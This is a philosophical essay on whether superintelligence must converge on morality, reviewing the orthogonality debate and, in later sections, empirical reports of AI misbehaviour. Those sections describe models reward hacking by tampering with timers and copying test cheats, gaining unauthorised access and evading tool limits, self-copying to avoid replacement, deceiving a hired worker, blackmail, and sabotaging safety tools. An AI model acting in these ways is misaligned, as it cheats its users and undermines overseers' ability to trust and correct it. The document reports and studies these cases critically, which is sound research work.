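Some defenders of convergence think that intelligence must bring morality with it, and others think only that it probably would. The best-known support for the claim of necessity is Immanuel Kant's view that reason requires morality. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) describes a tradition, from Kant to the contemporary philosopher Christine Korsgaard, which holds that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world becomes ethical by doing so. On this view, if intelligence also requires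 consistency, every superintelligence will be ethical.

Hume held the opposing view, that reason serves desires and does not choose them. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) argues for Hume's view in the case of AI and adds that even if Kant was right, his conclusion would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A short-sighted machine might lack these and still be extremely good at changing its surroundings to satisfy its desires.

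The Kantian guarantee depends on two links, one from intelligence to rationality and one from rationality to morality. Petersen reports an objection to the second from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, an emperor whose aim is to maximise suffering. This emperor's beliefs are consistent, his plans fit his aim, and he never regrets his orders later. A Kantian has to show that his policy is contradictory, not just horrible. Korsgaard and others have tried to show this, but the attempt remains controversial. If a Kantian replies that nobody so cruel could count as rational, then "rational" now includes being moral. That secures the second link but makes the first doubtful, because a very capable machine might not be rational in that sense.

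### From "must" to "probably"

The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes the more modest case. It assumes moral realism and argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including moral ones. It also argues that believing something is wrong is a good reason, and a motive, not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents will probably have goals that fit their moral beliefs, and that those beliefs will probably be true.

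The title overstates the argument. The post argues against Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals. It concedes that its argument does not refute the claim that a brilliant agent that wants paperclips is possible. It also allows that even a perfectly rational agent might not be moral, because other motives could outweigh the moral one.

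A commenter on the post objects that each step describes only a tendency, and that several tendencies in a row do not make the conclusion likely. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that moral realism is true, and that a superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of learning the moral truths, the same chance of then being moved by them, and the same chance of this motive prevailing over its others. The chance that it acts well is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The step from true beliefs in general to true moral beliefs is also weaker than it looks. Students with high average marks do not necessarily do well in every subject, and people can check beliefs about bridges and vaccines against results, while ethics has no obvious equivalent.

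There is little evidence on whether more intelligent people are more moral. In a summary of his paper for the blog New Work in Philosophy, Dung describes an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This may show that intelligence helps people see through a wicked ideology. But many of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish and had other reasons to oppose the Nazis, and all of them presumably had ordinary human sympathies to reason from. Another commenter on the forum post used a tool that predicts how people's answers to different questionnaire items correlate, and found no meaningful positive link between scores on a college entrance test and statements about doing good. This evidence is also weak, because people's descriptions of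 their own morality may not match their behavior.

A second forum post, *The domain of orthogonality*, argues that a dangerous machine could not avoid moral knowledge. People would resist being turned into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict what they would do. Human behavior depends partly on moral truths, so accurate prediction would require knowing those truths. If moral truths motivate whoever knows them, the machine would then change its plans. The post allows some exceptions, such as a machine so powerful that human resistance would not matter, and says that merely implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate the machine.

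The step from prediction to moral knowledge is probably the weakest. An anthropologist predicting which foods a religious community will refuse has to know what its members believe God has forbidden, but not whether God exists. A machine could likewise predict people's behavior from what they believe to be right. It would learn the moral truth only if it also worked out which of those beliefs were correct, and prediction might not require that.

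### A machine that has to learn its goal

Petersen's argument reaches ethics from the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is, rather than from moral realism. It is unclear whether staples count, or an object 20 nanometres long, or one too flimsy to use without snapping, or one that can never hold paper because the paper and the people have all become paperclips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal was.

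This seems impossible for a final goal. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, meeting that standard looks like its real goal, which is the point Häggström made to Lindenfors. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and answers it with specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making vague ends more specific. The standard is overall coherence among the machine's beliefs, its possible goals and the ways of reaching them, which Petersen regards as too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent and has to change. People seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, it is hard to say whether he has a new final goal or has learned what his old wish for happiness involved.

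The next step in the argument is about coherence over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined Hortense, who, like Parfit's imaginary man, is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems less like one agent with an odd preference than like two agents in conflict. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners in a single project.

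The boundary of the "self" is unclear for software. A program can copy itself, split or rewrite its memories, so there may be no sharp difference between a future version of the machine and a separate descendant that carries on its work. Petersen extends this idea back to the machine's designers. The machine continues a project they began, so working out its own goal involves working out theirs, and they presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use. The designers' goals are in turn continuous with those of other people. A machine that tries to make all these goals cohere is doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

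The backward step is the hardest to accept. People often know what their parents intended for them and choose something else without being obviously incoherent. A machine could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips and treat that as just a historical fact. The lack of a sharp line between oneself and others also does not require equal concern for everyone, since concern can fade by degrees. Petersen admits that the argument does not apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a given alloy, shape and size. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent.

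A 30 per cent chance that automatic ethics is real would matter for policy, though less than it might seem. Suppose someone thinks that a superintelligence without automatic ethics has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If automatic ethics rules out catastrophe, that 30 per cent chance lowers the overall risk from 10 per cent to 7. Häggström similarly concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it.

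### The ethics professor who does not care

Dung challenges the claim of necessity by examining what internalism means. The test case is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well and is completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might be an ethics professor who writes excellent papers, gives other people sound moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

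A strong internalist holds that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. Dung points out that strong internalists usually accept that there could be an amoralist professor, who calls acts wrong but doesn't care. They deny only that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements. The professor may use "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or may lack full command of the concept. Neither explanation implies that the professor is less intelligent than a colleague who cares.

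Strong internalism does not rule out a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that such a machine would not be making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

The reply exposes a conflict between the second and third premises of the argument for convergence. If moral knowledge is the ability to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence will probably have it, but the amoralist shows that an agent can have it and remain unmoved. If moral knowledge also requires the right motive, any agent that has it will be moved, but intelligence alone may not be enough to acquire it. A defender who uses the weaker sense of "knowledge" in the second premise and the stronger sense in the third is equivocating.

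A defender's best response is to claim that understanding morality causes any mind to care about it. This causal claim differs from the internalism that Dung discusses, and if true, it would rule out the killer machine. But it would need evidence from minds with motives very unlike ours, and the human evidence includes psychopaths, who may understand morality without caring about it.

Weaker forms of internalism help even less. Many philosophers hold that moral judgements motivate people only under some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence may well not be psychologically normal. And if being "practically rational" means being moved by moral reasons, then whether a superintelligence would be practically rational is the question at issue.

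### What a survey of philosophers can show

Dung notes that the premises are reasonably popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Among these specialists, 41 per cent favoured internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates, and 45 per cent favoured externalism, which denies this. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered the question on moral motivation, internalism was slightly ahead, by 41 per cent to 39, while 12 per cent were undecided and 6 per cent found the question too unclear to answer.

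These figures do not show how many philosophers accept the argument for convergence, which requires both realism and internalism. If the same metaethicists answered both questions, anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent of them could accept both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the figure lower than that. Realism and internalism are in tension partly because, if moral facts do not depend on what anyone wants, it seems a person could know them and ignore them.

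The survey did not cover moral scepticism, though Dung says scepticism plays only a minor role in current debates. It also did not cover whether moral motives override all others or whether internalism would hold for a machine, so a respondent could choose "internalism" and still expect a superintelligence to behave like the ethics professor.

### When realism is a premise and when it is a definition

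The forum post *Implications of moral realism on AI safety* states, "By (my) definition of moral realism, the orthogonality thesis is false". Its definition includes the claim that a perfectly rational agent would pursue only correct goals. Anyone may define the term this way, but the conclusion about AI depends on that added claim. A moral realist in the ordinary sense thinks only that some moral claims are true, and so has not accepted any claim about what rational agents pursue.

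Suppose a machine writes flawless essays on ethics and kills people for their iron. A defender of convergence who says that nobody could build such a machine, or that few machines would turn out that way, is making a substantive argument that relies on moral realism and could be wrong. A defender who says that the machine might exist but would not be truly intelligent has made morality part of the definition of intelligence, which does not make the machine any less dangerous.

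Someone who rejects convergence need not make the matching mistake of assuming that there are no moral truths. Bostrom explicitly allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent skilled at choosing means might still lack that comprehension. A moral realist who is an externalist can expect some superintelligences to know the moral truth and ignore it, while a realist who is also a sceptic can expect them never to find it.

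Those who reject convergence can still beg the question by defining intelligence to exclude moral insight. Häggström comes close to this when he reads "negative utility" as fewer wins at Go. He then considers the objection that this reading assumes subjectivism, the view that moral terms get their meaning from the speaker's own goals or attitudes.

### Natural alignment and the Psychopathy Pill

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) presents a version of the convergence view that separates convergence from moral realism. It uses "natural alignment" for cases in which an AI shares human values without being forced to, and describes two ways this could happen. The first relies on moral realism. Humans, machines and extraterrestrials can all arrive at the same mathematical theorem, so if moral truths are like mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them.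 Sekatskaya does not claim this is certain, partly because nobody knows how moral truths are discovered, and partly because free agents can break moral laws but not physical ones.

The second way does not require moral truths that are independent of all agents. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar streamlined bodies because both have to swim fast. Certain norms may likewise suit any intelligent social beings. For example, groups without a rule against killing their own members tend to die out. An AI might discover such norms for itself, or learn them from human writing and from its training.

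This gives some reason to expect agreement, but only while the AI gains from cooperating. A superintelligence that no longer needed people would have less use for the norms that made living with them possible. A rule against killing members of one's own group would protect humans only if the AI counted them as members. Sekatskaya recognises the problem and asks why a machine able to rewrite itself would not delete its moral sense.

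In one thought experiment, people are offered a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop them caring about babies and might make them enjoy killing babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now. An AI that identified with its values would similarly refuse to delete them. Sekatskaya thinks an AI could identify with its values in this way only if it were a free agent with a stable character, and if people recognised it as one and gave it rights. A coerced AI would treat the values as constraints to escape.

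The pill illustrates how an agent might keep its morality, but not how the agent acquired it. The paperclip maker would refuse a "compassion pill" for the same reason, since it would make fewer paperclips afterwards. The thought experiment therefore supports the view that a machine would keep whatever values it sincerely holds, good or bad. Much depends on whether human writing and training can give it good ones.

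### When the right answer is bad for people

Even if the whole argument for convergence succeeded, humanity might not survive. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the superintelligence would break down human bodies and turn their matter into hedonium.

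Bostrom suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe, some hundred billion galaxies, becomes hedonium, and the Milky Way remains a preserve for humans and other animals. But a machine that fully followed hedonistic utilitarianism would reject this, since the preserve would contain less pleasure than the same galaxy made into hedonium. People can choose this compromise only if they can still decide what the machine values, which requires the Tall Order to be false. Häggström points out that they would then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

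Dung remarks that if human extinction were the best outcome, people arguably ought not to resist it. Many readers will find it easier to doubt hedonistic utilitarianism, which is only one moral theory among many, than to accept that conclusion. The case still shows that predicting an AI will do what is right is different from predicting it will not kill us. People with mistaken moral views might also be unable to tell an AI that had found the moral truth from one that had gone wrong. Sekatskaya argues that an AI would have a duty to disobey its designers if it discovered that their list of values conflicted with the true one.

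### More than one place to settle

Reflection might instead lead to one of several stable end-points, as Häggström's picture of a moving goal allows. Each would have what mathematicians call a basin of attraction, here the set of starting values from which reflection leads to that end-point. A machine that began with cruelty might become a coherent Caligula, while one that began with a rough concern for people might refine that concern.

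Even if moral realism is true, there could be several end-points, if two actions were sometimes equally good and agents broke the ties differently. Some goals might also keep changing for as long as the agent reflects.

If reflection can lead to several end-points, it could correct small mistakes in the goals that developers give a machine, since similar starting goals lead to the same end-point. It would not correct a large mistake, and it could make matters worse if the machine's starting goals were just inside the range that leads to a wrong end-point. Nobody yet knows how many end-points there are, or how wide a range of starting goals leads to the good ones.

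## Intelligence as understanding

A definition of intelligence can exclude the paperclip maker without requiring moral knowledge. Many people who hold that real intelligence requires understanding conclude that there is little to fear from AI, but for opposite reasons. Some argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people want from it, and so would not turn them into paperclips. Others argue that computers understand nothing, so they are not intelligent and warnings about superintelligence are misplaced.

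### The nanny with the dopamine drip

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks stories in which a superintelligence causes disaster by following its instructions too literally. In the title story, programmers tell a machine to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, which comes from a dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, a machine learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard objected that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

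Loosemore's own argument is about consistency. He says any realistic machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that the drip plan results from such an error. Loosemore says the story makes sense only if the nanny replies "I don't care", and so treats its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. He argues that a machine in that position would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account, as human minds do. He accuses Legg and Hutter of hiding the contradiction behind a definition that lets people call such a machine intelligent.

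The argument works against a nanny whose goal is to do whatever the programmers meant by "happiness". Its reading of the word is a belief, and the programmers' protest is excellent evidence that the belief is false. But suppose the programmers mistakenly gave the nanny the goal of raising dopamine levels. This nanny can admit that its reasoning is fallible and recheck its chemistry. The protest shows that the programmers wanted something else, which the nanny may have known all along. Since the protest is no evidence that drips fail to raise dopamine, the nanny can reply "I don't care" without contradicting itself.

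The same difference explains a disagreement about safeguards. Yudkowsky considered adding code that would make a machine seek its programmers' approval, but worried that the machine might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with people first would rewire them before checking. His question is fair if the machine treats checking as a rule, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that treats approval as a quantity to maximise.

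### Instructions in plain English

Language models can discuss what their instructions mean, which no machine could do when Loosemore wrote. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this makes AI much easier to control. They define a language agent as a language model combined with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The surrounding program records what the agent observes, then prompts the model for a plan that fits the beliefs and desires. In one experiment, agents of this kind lived in a simulated town, where one of them, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the other residents to vote for him.

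Engineers who train a system with rewards have to express their goal as a number, and the number they choose often doesn't match the goal. One team wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the underside without stacking anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would instead tell a language agent, in English, to put the red brick on top of the blue one. They expect it not to flip the brick, because its language model has learned that flipping is a bad way to stack. People could also read the agent's plans in its files.

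They illustrate the effect on risk with an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10 per cent if artificial general intelligence arrives. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones of similar ability
- 0.65 that some systems then meet conditions that lead them to seek power
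- 0.4 that they permanently disempower humanity
- 0.95 that this is a catastrophe

If language agents cut the first and third figures by nine-tenths and the second by half, the result falls to about 0.05 per cent. If they cut the first and third by half and the second by a quarter, it falls only to 1.9 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption about how much safer language agents are, so the calculation shows what is at stake in the argument more than it supports the argument.

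This version of the hopeful view does not depend on a definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their argument works whether language agents really have beliefs and desires or merely behave as though they do. The argument does depend on the model using its knowledge to serve the goal in the file. They consider that a future model might develop aims of its own and plan a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly advanced those aims. They reply that the model would not know its answers were steering an agent. That reply is weaker now that developers train models specifically to work as agents.

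### Searle and the sceptics of language models

The dismissive view owes much to the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese questions. The person produces answers a Chinese speaker would accept by matching symbols, yet understands no Chinese. Searle thought a computer is in the same position.

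In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published Searle's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* quotes the central passage, where Searle says that superintelligent computers are no real danger because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle accepted that only behaviour matters if people just want a computer to fly aeroplanes or win at chess. But he held that a maliciously motivated superintelligence would need real malice, which is impossible without consciousness.

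The Oxford University Press blog post accepts the Chinese room argument but denies that it rules out a robot uprising, because the argument concerns only whether machines have inner experiences. The forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* quotes a similar reply, that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. Searle's concession that a computer can fly a plane without consciousness supports these replies, since such a computer can also crash the plane. Bostrom's argument does not require malice either. The paperclip maker harms people because they are in its way or contain useful materials.

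Recent sceptics have a better case when they examine particular reports of alarming behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares two famous stories with the transcripts. In one, the language model GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a visual puzzle and pretended to have poor eyesight. The researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it partway through what the worker could do. In the other, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid being replaced. The testers had told it to achieve its goal at all costs and supplied a message explaining how it might copy itself. These details are good evidence that neither model spontaneously developed a will to deceive or survive.

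The essay also gives a more general argument from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks a system can care about something only if it has to keep itself in existence. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which risks overheating when it does. This robot would have a stake in everything it did, and might ask to put off a task until tomorrow. A language model has no such stake, because what it says has no effect on whether it keeps existing.

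Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care, but a system with no stake in anything can still have a goal in Armstrong's sense, which refers only to behaviour. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is also sceptical of the scary stories, nevertheless tells Quanta Magazine that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". A sceptic who refuses to say that machines "understand" or "want" therefore still has to predict what they will do.

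### Understanding and caring

The hopeful view has a matching weakness, because "understanding an instruction" is ambiguous. It can mean being able to explain what the speaker intended, or it can also include acting on that intention. If it includes acting, a machine that understands its instructions obeys them by definition, so the nanny does not count as understanding. But the nanny may understand perfectly and still carry on if understanding only means being able to explain.

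Dung makes this distinction about morality, reading the orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence is independent of final goals, but not necessarily of moral reasoning. On this reading, a superintelligence might have to be better than anyone else at answering questions about what one ought to do, yet it might not care about the answers. If it didn't, improving its moral reasoning would not help, because better answers would give it no new motive.

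*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper sympathetic to the hopeful view, gives an example that supports the distinction. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet many would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. The paper explains that they also value fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A robber may understand these equally well. The restraint comes from what people value, so the hopeful argument needs a reason to expect a machine to value the same things.

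Doing what people mean is also different from doing what is right. A machine that perfectly carried out its user's intentions would do so even if the user wanted to poison someone.

### Railton's root connection

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests how understanding and caring might be connected in practice. He asks whether engineers could add ethical sensitivity to an already finished intelligence. If they could, they could presumably also remove it without making the system less capable. Railton explores the idea that they could not, because sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical features of a situation, such as harm or unfairness, have a "root connection" in how they develop. Removing one would then seriously damage the other.

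Part of the support comes from infants, who learn about the world largely by forming expectations and correcting them. People are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, so infants learn about causes and minds together. By nine months they can work out other people's goals from their behaviour, and by twelve to sixteen months they can connect means with goals. They also watch how adults treat third parties, and use this to decide whom to imitate or learn from. Railton compares this to how foraging animals form maps of the land that are not centred on themselves. By three or four, children will question a rule from someone in authority if they believe it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm.

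Research on psychopathy provides a different kind of evidence, finding that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others, contrary to their popular image as coldly rational. People with manipulative, "Machiavellian" personalities are a harder case for Railton, because they can be quite intelligent and successful. Railton answers that taking advantage of a community of people who share knowledge is easier than building and sustaining one, and that AI research needs the latter. Self-driving cars, for example, would presumably learn to drive safely much faster by pooling their data than by each using its data for its own advantage.

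This gives agents that learn together a reason to cooperate with one another, but little reason to care about anyone else. A fleet of cars could share all its data and give no weight to pedestrians, and many copies of one AI could treat people the same way. The manipulative individuals are evidence that ability and concern for others are separate, since they have considerable ability without much concern. The findings about psychopaths favour a connection between the two, but a single underlying impairment might cause both the poor planning and the lack of moral concern.

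Dung objects that arguments like Railton's connect intelligence with moral reasoning and neglect final goals. This is slightly unfair to Railton, who defines ethical sensitivity as a capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them, which includes conduct. But the evidence about infants mostly concerns detection. Railton also separately requires that an artificial system with something like empathy become skilled at modelling what others want and give their goals weight for their own sake. Modelling what others want is plainly useful for prediction, but the hypothesis needs evidence that a system cannot become good at it without also giving others' goals this weight.

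### Values that came with evolution

Heylighen uses an evolutionary argument to connect intelligence with values more directly. He argues that animals could not rely on natural selection to correct their mistakes, because they would die in the process, so they evolved internal substitutes for selection. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. The taste is both an evaluation of the berry and an implicit prediction of illness. Animals likewise use vision to pick out dangers and opportunities, and largely ignore the neutral background. Because knowledge and values evolved together, Heylighen calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden".

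Heylighen claims that an agent needs values to narrow its options, because there are so many of them. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000. Heylighen thinks that language models narrow their options using values they absorb from human writing. A language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

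An agent can discard most possibilities without having human values. A chess program does so by estimating each position's chance of winning, and this involves no moral concern. As for the values that evolution did supply, Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and traces wars and struggles for dominance to the same source. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the claim that evolved intelligence came with values, but not that those values were good.

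Heylighen's optimism about AI rests instead on how people make it. Developers select language models for usefulness, and the models learn from authors who mostly want to be acceptable to their readers. This plausibly explains why models give decent answers by default. But experiments with coding tasks suggest that Heylighen is wrong to say that unethical continuations are so improbable that a language model "will simply not make them".

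### What would count as a refutation

By Dung's test, an argument refutes the orthogonality thesis only if it shows that some problem-solving ability is impossible to have or acquire without particular final goals. Showing that an intelligent system needs some values is not enough, since the chess program's preference for winning positions would meet that requirement.

A goal might be necessary for keeping an ability, or only for acquiring it. A child may learn to read because she wants to please her teacher, and still be able to read after she stops caring what the teacher thinks. If a system needed concern for others only to acquire its abilities, it could later lose the concern and keep the abilities. Railton's suggestion is stronger, because it implies that removing ethical sensitivity would damage abilities the system already had.

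Dung's test may be slightly too strict. Suppose that learning to understand people always caused a system to care about them. Caring would then be a result of understanding, not a precondition for it, but no system could understand people without caring about them. This would still be a problem for the orthogonality thesis, which requires that the ability and the goal be separable, regardless of which comes first.

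A direct test of entanglement would be to train many systems with the same design, data and computing power, varying only the goals that training rewards. If systems with indifferent or cruel goals always failed to learn something the others learned, that would be strong evidence of entanglement. Dung thinks reinforcement learning already provides evidence against it for narrower tasks, with some limits, such as when rewards are too rare to learn from.

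Most of the available evidence about large models is less direct. It concerns three things that people tend to conflate as "understanding": how well a model performs tasks, how well it judges what is right or what people intend, and what it actually does. Entanglement predicts that all three will improve together, while separation predicts that one can improve without the others.

### Task ability and moral judgement

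Task ability and moral judgement seem to improve together. Heylighen cites research in which language models became better at moral reasoning as they became better at reasoning in general. Recent chatbots seem to reach the highest levels of Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from self-interest through conventional norms to universal principles. Railton's hypothesis predicts this, but the findings support it less if the improvement comes from safety training, as Myers and Everett think it does in their own similar evidence. Dung can also accept the findings, because they concern the answers models give and don't establish how models act.

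### Recognising a cheat and using it

The clearest evidence that a model's conduct can differ from its judgement is in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models tasks in software development and AI research. It found that some models raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. On one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned that answer, and interfered with the timer so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

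On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, where o3 could see the whole scoring function, and METR found it in every run of one of these tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

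This is a serious problem for the argument that language agents will not exploit a badly specified goal because they understand what was intended. Earlier game-playing systems had no understanding of their designers' intentions, whereas o3 could say that its plan was not what the user wanted. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploit was what the user intended, so those cases look more like misunderstanding. It might also have treated the tests as puzzles in which unusual solutions were welcome, and METR admits that the real-world framing was still somewhat contrived. The questions were about the user's intention, not about right and wrong, and cheating in a coding test does not reveal a model's final goal.

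More recent cases involve real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which versions of its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

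The false information about the simulation makes the original incidents poor evidence of a gap between judgement and conduct, but a follow-up test is better evidence. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. However, the models never departed from the exercises they had been given, did not try to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task.

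Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects. The conduct was unwanted, but without knowing what Claude understood its instructions to permit, one cannot tell whether it misjudged the limits or ignored them.

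### The same model in different company

A model's behavior can also change a great deal while its trained abilities stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

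Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent did. One of the experiments varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

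The models' weights (the numbers set during training) did not change, and neither did the rule against cheating. This suggests that conduct depends on much more than what a model has learned to do. But the teammate's code may have shown agents how to cheat, or its acceptance may have persuaded them that cheating was allowed. Only the first explanation separates conduct from judgement.

Vaid tried to tell these apart by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents who saw an accepted cheat often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying it. These agents may have acted on their judgement of what was permitted, so they are weaker evidence for separation than o3, which cheated while saying that the user would not want it. But many agents copied cheats that the system had clearly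 rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results still cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It had evidently understood the problem, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it didn't cheat. Someone who believes in entanglement could cite this as a case of ability, judgement and conduct going together. But other models noticed enough to write working cheats and used them, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the contrast. The ranking may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

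### Changing conduct through training

Some forms of conduct do seem to be linked. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a paper about reward hacking in training that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

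Learning to cheat at programming seems to have changed how the model behaved elsewhere, which counts against the idea that each goal or habit is independent of all the others. It does not support the hopeful view, because bad conduct spread. The misconduct also had not made the model incapable, since sabotage and concealment take some skill.

Training can improve conduct as well. Anthropic found leading models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and later reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Its newer case studies still include agents that altered records or hid a change to code. If changes in training can make capable models behave better or worse, developers have to produce good conduct themselves and cannot count on understanding to supply it.

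## Intelligence as an evaluative concept

The arguments so far treat "intelligence" as the name of an ability and disagree about which ability it is. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, instead examines the concept's uses and finds that people have often used it to justify the power of some groups over others.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. On this view, anyone who defines or measures intelligence must decide which behaviour is desirable, and that decision brings in ethical values whether or not they notice. Health is also a thick concept. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which nobody can measure without a view about what it is to live well. The paper treats such value choices as matters of reasonable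 disagreement rather than flaws, and objects when technical language hides them.

### Ranking people

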